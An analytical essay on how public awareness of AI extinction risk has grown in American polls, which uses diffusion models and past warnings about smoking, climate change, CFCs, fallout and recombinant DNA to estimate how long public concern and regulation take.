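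Agree-or-disagree survey questions are hard to interpret because people often agree with opposing statements. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, but a headline based only on the 69.5% would make the public sound more hostile to AI than it is.

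The choice of sample can distort a poll's results more than the wording of its questions. Prolific and YouGov rely on volunteers, although YouGov weights its samples to match the population. Pew and Quinnipiac use probability samples, which are drawn at random from the population. Roser cites a poll of volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a probability sample the same question, the figure was 3%. Careless clicking distorts results most when few people truly hold a view. The Observatory's open question is partly protected against this because respondents have to type an answer.

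Roser compared five surveys from 2026 that used probability samples but worded their questions differently. In all five, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. The share who were positive depended on the answer options. Only 9% chose the positive answer in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which both offered a middle option. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm.

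Absolute levels of concern are therefore unreliable, but repeating an identical question is a reasonable way to measure change. Asking the same people both times is better, because it avoids differences caused by drawing a new sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did this with a panel of American adults, 93% of whom took both its winter and summer surveys.

### Why more people name AI but no more say they worry

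The Observatory measures unprompted awareness, while YouGov measures concern, which people can report without having thought about AI and extinction before. Their figures can therefore differ without contradicting each other. In April 2023, 12% named AI unprompted and 46% said they were concerned when asked. By the spring of 2026, concern was 45%, while unprompted awareness was between the 24% measured in December and the 34% measured in August.

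The most likely explanation is that many of the people who now name AI would have said they were worried in 2023 if asked. The warnings have reached people who were receptive to them but haven't persuaded many others. This is partly guesswork, because the two series come from different samples and neither follows individuals over time.

In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of YouGov's first poll, one commenter argued that when people are asked about a subject they know nothing about, their answers don't reflect real beliefs, are easy to sway and don't affect how they vote. Another replied that the poll still showed how people would react if the subject became prominent. Both had a point. Many of the worries people reported in 2023 were probably shallow, but the later growth in unprompted awareness suggests that the idea stuck with some people.

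The 45% figure isn't necessarily a ceiling, because concern fell and rose again within three years and is now growing among some groups. But the growth the Observatory recorded doesn't alone show that a majority is within reach. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 survey for the Observatory, thought majority support for rules specifically on extinction was still unlikely. People who named AI often supported far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause, as did some who didn't name it.

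### Why so few people put AI first

Salience is the furthest behind. In July 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked 1,793 adults which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Answering in their own words, 2% named technology or AI. The economy came first at 27%, and another 27% had no answer. Shortly before the November elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities.

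AI's 2% is not as low as it sounds, because the question allowed only one answer. Crime and public safety also got 2%, and education and the environment got 1% each. When Pew gave another 1,761 people a list of five issues, 19% chose healthcare, compared with 4% on the open question. If AI had been on the list, it would probably have scored above 2% too, even though no more people would have been thinking about it.

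Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll that asked the same people about both extinction and priorities. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A full 25% of voters were in the first group but not the second, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. (Congressional staff seem to have noticed. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior staffers expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.)

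The same figures imply that most voters who put AI near the top of their priorities did not expect extinction. About 2% of all voters prioritised AI and expected extinction, while about 4% prioritised it without expecting extinction. These figures are rough because of rounding, but a politician who sees AI rising up the list of priorities shouldn't assume that voters want action on its largest risks.

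Jain explains the gap by saying that dangers stay theoretical until people see them in their own lives. YouGov's spring 2026 poll is good evidence for this. It found that 61% of Americans expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. The same pattern appears with jobs. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

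Many people also expect AI to stay roughly as it is. In the spring 2026 poll, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at various tasks and how it would compare in ten years. On creating software, 34% thought AI was already better than professionals, and 37% thought it would be in a decade. On scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. About a fifth of people were unsure each time. People expected a little more progress in medical diagnosis, where the share rose from 22% to 31%.

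More people seem to be aware of the danger than of how soon it might arrive. These answers are hard to reconcile with how fast AI had already been improving, and they may be the most worrying results in any of these polls. Someone who expects AI in 2036 to do science about as well as today's AI has no reason to treat the risk as urgent, even if extinction sounds frightening when a pollster mentions it.

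People may also see no way to act on their worries by voting. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, reported by Labow, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity, but said of AI, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it".

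### Young adults and liberals

Pew's average has stayed flat since 2023 because two large changes mostly cancelled out. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited about AI fell from 42% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, then rose to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. It changed by three points or less among people aged 30 to 49 and those 65 and older. Margins of error are wider for age groups than for the whole sample, but the 16-point rise among adults under 30 between 2024 and 2026 is unlikely to be chance.

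Worry about jobs probably explains some of the change among young adults. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026. But young people were already more worried about extinction than older people. In YouGov's April 2023 retest, 60% of under-30s were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. On Pew's general question that year, however, the oldest group was the most concerned. Older people seem to dislike AI in daily life without expecting it to end humanity.

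Concern about AI has also become more politically divided. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. That same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious.

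| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% | 18% | YouGov |
| February to March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | Roser |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
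| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |

The gap looks wider in the later rows, but the numbers come from different questions, so they don't measure how fast it has grown. The August 2025 result is particularly misleading because people could choose only three causes of extinction. Climate change was one of the three for 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for other causes such as AI. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives are better evidence of a growing split because they compare answers about the same danger over time.

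Two commenters discussing YouGov's first poll anticipated this. One guessed that AI risk would eventually become a liberal issue, and the other joked that the parties would agree "until someone tells them which side their team supports". President Trump has since opposed slowing AI down, which may have told Republicans which side to take, but we can't tell from these polls whether it changed anyone's mind.

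The political split matters because Trump's term runs until January 2029, more than a year past the earliest of the possible deadlines, and growing worry among liberals puts little pressure on a Republican president. But AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. More than half of Republicans also thought AI was developing too fast, so Trump could support a slowdown without going against most Republican voters.

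## What do studies of how technologies and news spread say about speed?

The polls suggest that many people have heard warnings about AI, but that the number who are worried has not grown much. Long before AI, researchers who study diffusion found a similar gap between hearing of something and acting on it. The best-known example involves farmers and seed.

### Iowa farmers and a better seed

Hybrid corn went on sale to Iowa farmers in 1928. As Rogers (1983) recounts in *Diffusion of Innovations*, it yielded about 20% more per acre than ordinary corn and coped better with drought. But farmers had to buy new seed every year instead of saving their own. For *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, the sociologists Ryan and Gross set out in the summer of 1941 to interview all 259 farmers in two small communities and learn why some took up the seed quickly and others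 held out. They asked each farmer when he had adopted it, where he had got his information and how much of his corn was hybrid each year.

All but two of the farmers had adopted the seed by 1941, and adoption followed an S-curve over time. After five years 10% had adopted it, and after eight years 40% had. Ryan and Gross considered this extremely rapid compared with the adoption of other farming practices that scientists recommended, even though some farmers adopted the seed at least ten years before others.

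Most of the delay came after farmers had heard of the seed. Rogers puts the average time between first hearing of it and deciding to adopt it at about nine years. The average farmer then took another three or four years to go from a small trial plot to planting only the new seed.

Nine years is probably too long for the average gap between hearing of the seed and adopting it. The adoption dates imply that the average farmer adopted in about 1937, so he would have heard of the seed in about 1928, when it had only just gone on sale. The farmers were also recalling events from up to 13 years earlier. In a later study of a new antibiotic, many doctors said they had started prescribing it earlier than a sample of pharmacy records showed. But if the average farmer actually heard in 1931, the news would have taken three years to reach him, and he would have taken another six to act on it.

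Some of the farmers' hesitation may have been sensible. *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, a report on the same episode, argues that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936. It attributes early adoption to a sustained campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, and later adoption to drought. Wallace, who headed the department, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. If the report is right, the evidence was mixed, and slowness to accept it doesn't fully explain why some farmers waited. People who hear warnings about AI are in a similar position, since experts disagree about the size of the risk.

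### Media inform people, but peers persuade them

Rogers divides the path from hearing about an innovation to lasting use into five stages. In the knowledge stage, a person learns that the innovation exists and roughly how it works. In the persuasion stage, they form a favourable or unfavourable attitude to it. They then decide whether to adopt it (decision), put it to use (implementation), and look for reassurance, at which point they may give it up (confirmation). Some researchers add an earlier stage for people who have never heard of the innovation, according to *Planned Behavior Change*, a guide from the University of Florida's agricultural institute (UF/IFAS).

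Different sources of information matter at different stages. Mass media are better than personal contacts at spreading knowledge but worse at changing attitudes. The typical Iowa farmer first heard of hybrid corn from a salesman, but neighbours were the most common source of persuasion.

In the antibiotic study, sociologists from Columbia University followed the drug's spread among doctors in four Illinois cities in the 1950s. Doctors learned about the drug from clinical trial results in medical journals and from drug company representatives, who brought free samples. But the average doctor started prescribing it only after hearing about a colleague's experience with it. Almost all the doctors whom several others had named as friends were using it by the eighth of the 17 months that the study covered. Adoption among the other doctors then rose quickly.

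The first person to take up an idea can also be too unusual to influence anyone. Rogers describes a study of how a new way of teaching mathematics spread among 38 school superintendents around Pittsburgh. The first to adopt it, in 1958, travelled widely, but none of the other 37 talked to him. The method spread only after a group of six friends adopted it, including the three superintendents that others looked to for advice. There were 5 adopters by the end of 1959, 15 a year later and all 38 by the end of 1963.

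Most warnings about AI have come from scientists, company employees and journalists, who are well placed to tell people about the risk but are rarely their friends or neighbours. If awareness of AI risk spreads as hybrid corn did, we would expect people to hear about the risk before they are convinced of it. That fits the American polls, in which unprompted awareness grew much faster than concern. But we would expect the same pattern if people had heard the arguments from their friends and found them weak.

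### The Bass model

In 1969, the marketing scholar Frank Bass turned this distinction between outside information and imitation into a formula. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the model as

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF).

Here 1 − F is the share who haven't adopted yet. The second bracket is the rate at which they do so. It has a constant part, p, for influences from outside the group, such as advertising or news, and a part that grows with the number of adopters, qF, for imitation and word of mouth. If p were zero, this would be the logistic formula, with q as its speed. Starting from no adopters, the solution is

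F(t) = (1 − e^(-(p+q)t))/(1 + (q/p)e^(-(p+q)t)).

Setting F to one half and solving for t gives the time it takes to reach half the eventual adopters:

t = ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q).

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) combined 213 applications of such models from 15 articles. The average values were p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, according to *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004). With these values and time in years, people who know no adopters adopt at a rate of about 3% a year. Once half the eventual adopters have adopted, the rate for the others is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. The model reaches this halfway point in about six and a half years.

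| Case | p | q | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average values | 0.03 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| Outside influence doubled | 0.06 | 0.38 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Imitation doubled | 0.03 | 0.76 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Imitation halved | 0.03 | 0.19 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |

Doubling outside influence shortens the time to reach the first 10% by 11 months, but going from 10% to 90% still takes more than eight years. Doubling imitation cuts this second stage from nine and a half years to just over five. More news coverage would therefore help a new warning start to spread, but once a sizeable minority is convinced, it matters more whether those people convince others.

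The average values also give a rough standard for judging how fast awareness of AI risk has spread. A Bass curve with those values, starting from the 7% of Americans who named AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's survey of December 2022, reaches 15% in April 2024, 30% in December 2025 and 37% in August 2026. The Observatory measured 15%, 24% and 34% in those months. So the share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction has grown about as fast as adoption of an average new product, or slightly slower. This calculation assumes that everyone will eventually name AI, which five small surveys can't confirm.

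There are good reasons to expect a warning to spread less well than the average product. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn point out in *The Bass Model* that most of the data come from products that succeeded, and that little is known about the sales patterns of those that failed. The average q of 0.38 therefore mostly reflects products that caught on. The basic model also allows only for favourable word of mouth, but someone who hears a warning may tell friends it is nonsense. It assumes that anyone can meet anyone else, so it leaves out groups of like-minded people among whom an idea could get stuck.

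People who worry about AI risk can also stop worrying. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the model in which adopters drop out at a constant rate. If p and q have their average values and a tenth of convinced people lose interest each year, the convinced share of the population levels off at 76%. If imitation is half as strong, that share levels off at 59%. The temporary dip in Americans' concern after 2023 suggests that some people lose interest in AI risk.

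Fitting p and q to early data on AI risk, instead of using averages, would not solve the problem. Albers cites research showing that the estimates change as more data arrive. When the number of observed adopters grows by 10%, the estimated number of eventual adopters rises by about 5%, the estimate of p rises by 15% and the estimate of q falls by 10%. Forecasters who fit the model early therefore tend to overestimate imitation and underestimate how many people will eventually adopt the product.

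### From decades to years

Technologies used to spread much more slowly than in these examples. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

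| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag from invention |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and it may take many more years to reach most people there. The mobile network data cover everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Fink and colleagues discarded 43% of their country-technology pairs because the estimates were implausible or imprecise, and some of the estimates they kept still date a country's adoption of a technology to before its invention.

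Lags are clearly getting shorter, but it's unclear how quickly. The equation that Fink and colleagues fitted to all their technologies implies an average lag of about eight years for a technology invented in 2022, while their equation for technologies invented after 1990 implies a year and a half. The second equation is based on only three generations of mobile networks, which companies could build partly on existing masts and phones.

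Generative AI, which produces text or images, spread faster at first than the internet or personal computers did. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and personal computers after three. Bick, Blandin and Deming, who ran the survey, now put the figure for the third quarter of 2024 slightly higher, at 44.6%. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows the share rising to 54.5% a year later and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

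An average product in the Bass model would have had only about 7% of its eventual users by August 2024, and would have needed about six years to reach the 44.6% that generative AI had reached by then. The average product would then take about 19 months to go from 44.6% to 61.8%. Generative AI took 21, so its growth has been about average since its exceptionally fast start. One reason for the early lead is that trying a free chatbot on a computer you already own is much cheaper than buying a computer.

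The number of AI users overstates how much AI has changed people's lives. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users say they use it every week, but only a quarter of users, or about 15% of adults, use it every day. Half of employees used AI in their jobs in February 2026, but only 28% did so daily or weekly, according to a Gallup poll covered in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data in which only about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while a separate survey found that about 41% of people used generative AI for work. Many employees may be using AI that their employer hasn't adopted.

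Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow a logistic S-curve once researchers count how intensively people use them, rather than just how many people have them. Measures of AI risk awareness probably have the same problem, because a yes-or-no poll question counts someone who thinks about the danger every day the same as someone who thinks about it only when asked.

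### News can reach everyone in an afternoon

When President Kennedy was shot in November 1963, nearly every American adult knew within hours. Paul Sheatsley and Jacob Feldman measured this in a national survey, and Bradley Greenberg interviewed people in San Jose, California. In both studies, about half the respondents first heard the news from another person rather than from radio or television. People who had heard the broadcasts told neighbours, colleagues and strangers.

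Greenberg compared 18 news events and found that word of mouth mattered most for the biggest stories and for small ones that interested only a few people. People learned of the events in between mainly from the media and seldom passed them on. Most warnings about AI seem to be in that middle group, because they are prominent enough to make the news but people wouldn't go out of their way to tell others about them.

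The shooting was also easy to believe. Every broadcaster reported it, so listeners could check by switching channels, and believing it didn't require them to do anything. A warning that AI could end humanity concerns an event that hasn't happened, experts dispute it, and taking it seriously might mean changing a vote or giving up a useful product. Such a warning could reach almost everyone in a day through modern media, but the case of the Iowa farmers suggests persuading people could still take years.

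### Why warnings spread more slowly than products

Rogers lists five characteristics that affect how quickly people adopt something new. Hybrid seed rates well on nearly all of them, but a warning about AI rates poorly.

| Characteristic | Hybrid seed | A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over what it replaces | A bigger harvest for the farmer who buys it | A lower risk for everyone, including people who ignore the warning |
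| Fit with experience and values | Farmers already grew corn | Most people's experience of AI is a helpful chatbot |
| Complexity | Planted like other seed | Requires thinking about systems that don't exist yet |
| Ease of trying it out | One small plot | A country can try out a rule, but not the catastrophe it should prevent |
| Visible results | Neighbours can see the crop | Successful prevention looks like a false alarm |

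The last row describes a general problem with preventive ideas, which people adopt now to avoid something that might happen later. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) argues that preventive behaviour, such as eating less salt, installing a burglar alarm or buying flood insurance, is particularly hard to bring about. If no flood comes, the neighbours of someone who bought insurance see no benefit from it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of safer sex, and give the difficulty of observing it as one possible reason for slow adoption. In the Bass model, a preventive idea would have a low q, because adopters have few visible results for others to imitate. Halving q delays the 90% mark by more than seven years.

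Accepting a warning about AI does not make a person safer, because protection depends on what companies and governments do. A person worried about flooding, by contrast, can buy insurance without anyone else's agreement. Rogers distinguishes decisions that individuals make for themselves from collective decisions, which a group makes by consensus, and authority decisions, which a few people with power make for everyone else. Authority decisions are usually the fastest, and collective decisions are usually slower than individual ones.

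Car seat belts have involved all three. At first, American drivers chose whether to pay for them. A 1968 federal law then put belts in every new car, so their spread no longer depended on persuading each buyer, though people could still leave them unfastened. Cars of the 1974 model year wouldn't start until everyone in the front had buckled up, which angered so many people that Congress reversed the requirement. A few officials can therefore act much faster than a population changes its mind, but they may have to reverse a decision that the public isn't ready to accept.

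### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

Slow diffusion delays awareness, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the slow diffusion of AI itself is a reason for calm. They say that models can become more capable very quickly without much speeding up the development of useful products or the rate at which people and organisations change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most harmful, as in medicine, because of caution and regulation. On this view, AI's effects will build up gradually, and institutions will have time to notice and correct problems.

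The adoption data partly support them. Only about 18% of American firms had adopted AI three years after ChatGPT's release, and most users don't use it daily. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also reports that, on balance, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. Slow adoption probably pushes the deadline back for job losses, which depend on employers reorganising work. But most working-age adults came to use AI within four years, so it is spreading faster than electricity did.

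The argument is much weaker for dangers that don't depend on widespread use. Some could arise during development, because a company can use a new model to automate its own research before selling it to anyone. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there. If people lost control of a system at that stage, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't help. Other dangers need only a few users. If 100 million people have access to a model and one in a million wants to do harm, that is 100 people, and a single competent one might be enough to attack a power network. Average adoption times are misleading here because the danger can come from the earliest adopters, and even in rural Iowa the first adopters were ten years ahead of the last.

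Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the best defences against misuse lie outside the model, such as fixing vulnerable software or checks by companies that sell dangerous materials. They also doubt that a system could do catastrophic harm just by being very capable, unless people first gave it power over important things. That second point is hard to settle with diffusion studies because it depends on what a highly capable system could do from inside a laboratory.

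But the defences have to spread too. Fink and colleagues point out that even clearly superior technologies can spread slowly when institutions are rigid or when the people who must pay for the technology gain little from it. A power company that takes ten years to adopt AI may also take years to replace old software that attackers could use AI to exploit.

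## How long did it take to recognise earlier technological dangers?

Warnings about earlier dangers are a closer comparison for AI risk than hybrid corn and other products. Three dates matter for each danger: the first credible warning, the point at which most of the public knew of the danger or believed in it, and the first binding measure against it. The gap between the first two dates corresponds roughly to A in the inequality A + L < D, and the gap between the last two to L. The time from the first warning to the first binding measure ranged from eleven weeks for COVID-19 to 33 years for asbestos.

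### Smoking: most people had heard, but few believed it

In 1950, research teams in Britain and the United States published large case-control studies of lung cancer, which compared the histories of people who had the disease with those of similar people who didn't. In the British study, by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, only 2 of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men in hospital with other illnesses. Gallup had found in 1949 that 60% of Americans already thought smoking was harmful, although follow-up questions suggested they had milder harms in mind than people do today.

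News of the link between smoking and lung cancer spread quickly. In Gallup polls compiled by Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018) in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*, 82% of Americans had heard or read by January 1954 that smoking might cause lung cancer, and 90% had by June. But in both polls, only 39% thought smoking was one of the causes.

The share of Americans who believed that smoking causes lung cancer reached 50% in mid-1957, just after the American Cancer Society released a report that 77% of Americans heard about. George Gallup called that 77% "a phenomenal figure in polling annals". Over the next six polls, the share who believed moved between 44% and 55%, and in June 1962 it was 47%, lower than five years before. It stayed above 50% only from July 1963, when it was 53%.

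In January 1964, the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesman on public health, released a report by an expert committee that called smoking a cause of lung cancer. By March, 62% of Americans agreed, up nine points from eight months earlier. The rise was well outside the margin of error, and it followed a single authoritative statement of evidence that was mostly years old. Belief then spread more slowly again, reaching 81% in 1977.

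Fitting the logistic curve to the first and last of these figures gives an r of 0.08 per year, so belief would take about 55 years to go from 10% to 90%. The share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction has grown about six times as fast since 2022. But adding AI to a list of three possible causes takes less conviction than accepting that the cigarettes you smoke cause cancer.

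The law followed soon after a lasting majority formed. In January 1965, a Harris poll cited by Marist Poll found that 62% of Americans supported warning labels on cigarette packs, and Congress required them that year. The labels were a weak measure. According to Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, the share of Americans who smoked stayed between 40% and 45% until 1972, the year after cigarette advertising ended on radio and television. It then fell from 43% to 28% by 1989. Fifteen years passed between the first strong evidence and the first law, and another seven before smoking began to decline steadily.

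### Manufactured doubt

The tobacco industry worked to prolong doubt about whether smoking was dangerous. In 1954, the six major American cigarette makers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* describes it as a source of well-paid work for scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence. The committee continued under another name until the late 1990s, when state attorneys general forced the industry to close it.

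Critics call this strategy manufactured doubt. A tobacco company that uses it only has to convince people that scientists still disagree, not that its product is safe. This gives smokers a reason to keep smoking and politicians a reason to wait for more research. Paying for research also makes the company look responsible.

Gallup's figures are roughly what we would expect if the strategy worked. Evidence against smoking accumulated between January 1954 and June 1961, but the share of Americans who denied that smoking caused lung cancer fell only from 29% to 27%, and the share with no opinion from 27% to 23%. We can't tell how much the industry contributed to this, because more than four in ten adults smoked and had their own reasons to disbelieve bad news.

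Other industries have used similar methods. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes how producers of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, hired public relations and "product defence" firms to dispute evidence that legal exposure levels were making workers ill. When the producers could no longer credibly deny the harm, they found a new argument for delay. The leaded petrol industry had little evidence to dispute for decades, because almost all the research came from the industry itself or from scientists it paid.

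### Climate change: quick awareness and slow law

By the end of the 1970s, scientists had largely concluded that the planet would warm, though they didn't expect the warming to be evident until around 2000, according to a history published by the American Institute of Physics. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. This makes 1979 a reasonable date for the first credible warning, although scientists had raised the possibility of warming much earlier.

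Public awareness of the greenhouse effect rose suddenly in 1988. In 1981, 38% of American adults said they had heard or read about it, according to the American Institute of Physics, and in 1986 the figure was only 39%. In the hot, dry summer of 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. The science had changed little since 1986, but the weather had made it newsworthy, and by September 58% of adults had heard of the greenhouse effect.

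As with smoking, people could hear of the greenhouse effect without accepting the science behind it. *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming* (Nisbet and Myers, 2007) reviewed more than 70 surveys and treated awareness, understanding of the causes and belief that the science was certain as separate trends. The American Institute of Physics describes how, after 1988, corporations and conservatives spent large sums to encourage denial.

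Governments responded quickly at first. In 1992 they agreed a United Nations convention on climate change, but it contained no binding limits on emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits for rich countries, but it did not come into force until 2005, 17 years after Hansen's testimony. It did little to restrain the two largest emitters, because the United States never ratified it and China had no obligations under it. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, wrote that many of the countries that had accepted limits were not complying.

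### The ozone layer: four years to a ban

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The timeline in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) includes a press conference at which the two chemists said that losing even 10% of the ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a boycott and a ban.

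The campaign began within months. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) records that an environmental group petitioned in November 1974 for an immediate ban on spray cans containing the gases. Early the next year, a character in the hit television comedy *All in the Family* called a can of hair spray a killer. Sales are a better guide than polls to how quickly the message spread, and Sunstein (2008) reports that Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half.

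Regulators were more cautious. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* shows that the federal product safety agency rejected the petition in July 1975 for lack of evidence. But a task force reporting to the Federal Council for Science and Technology had already set out a schedule under which restrictions could start by January 1978 if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the risk. The Academy confirmed it in September 1976 but advised waiting before regulating. Two agencies proposed a phase-out the next month, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in non-essential sprays. Agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger a rule probably saved time, because officials didn't have to reopen the argument once they had it.

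The aerosol industry fought back with a publicity campaign, which Beder, in *Examples of Environmental Reporting*, credits with delaying a ban for several years. One trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were working for the KGB. Even so, the opposition was weaker than the tobacco industry's because the companies did not stay united. SC Johnson, one of the largest makers of sprays, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and advertised its decision. By the time of the federal ban, almost every American manufacturer had switched away from CFCs.

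An international agreement took much longer. Most of Europe kept using CFCs in sprays, although European companies were selling CFC-free versions in the United States. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and NASA's pictures of the "ozone hole" made it famous. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. By 2017, countries had phased out 99% of the substances the protocol controls.

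The ozone case is the best precedent for people who want action on AI before a disaster. The 1974 warning that CFCs could destroy ozone was a prediction from chemistry, and the United States banned their use in most aerosol sprays seven years before anyone published a clear account of the damage over Antarctica. However, the ban required only a small change from Americans, who gave up one kind of propellant in products such as deodorant.

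### Nuclear fallout: nine years to a treaty

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose 23 crew members all developed radiation sickness. One of them died that September. Physicists had known about fallout since the first bomb test in 1945, but newspapers could now photograph a boat and crew that it had harmed.

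By 1957, about half of Americans told Gallup that fallout was a real danger. Scientists then traced radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth, showing that fallout reached families far from any test site. In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came into force that October.

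Public fear was one of several causes of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both superpowers a new reason to reduce tensions. The treaty also let them keep testing underground, which removed most of the fallout without requiring them to give up their weapons. France and China didn't sign and continued to test in the open air.

### Recombinant DNA: experts who didn't wait for the public

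Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with it, because nobody knew whether organisms carrying it could spread or cause disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to work out safety rules. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

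The whole process took two years, and most Americans had probably never heard of the subject. Most of the wider public argument came afterwards. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, the city council halted some experiments in the summer of 1976. The wait for public worry, A, can therefore be close to zero if the people who create the danger also warn about it.

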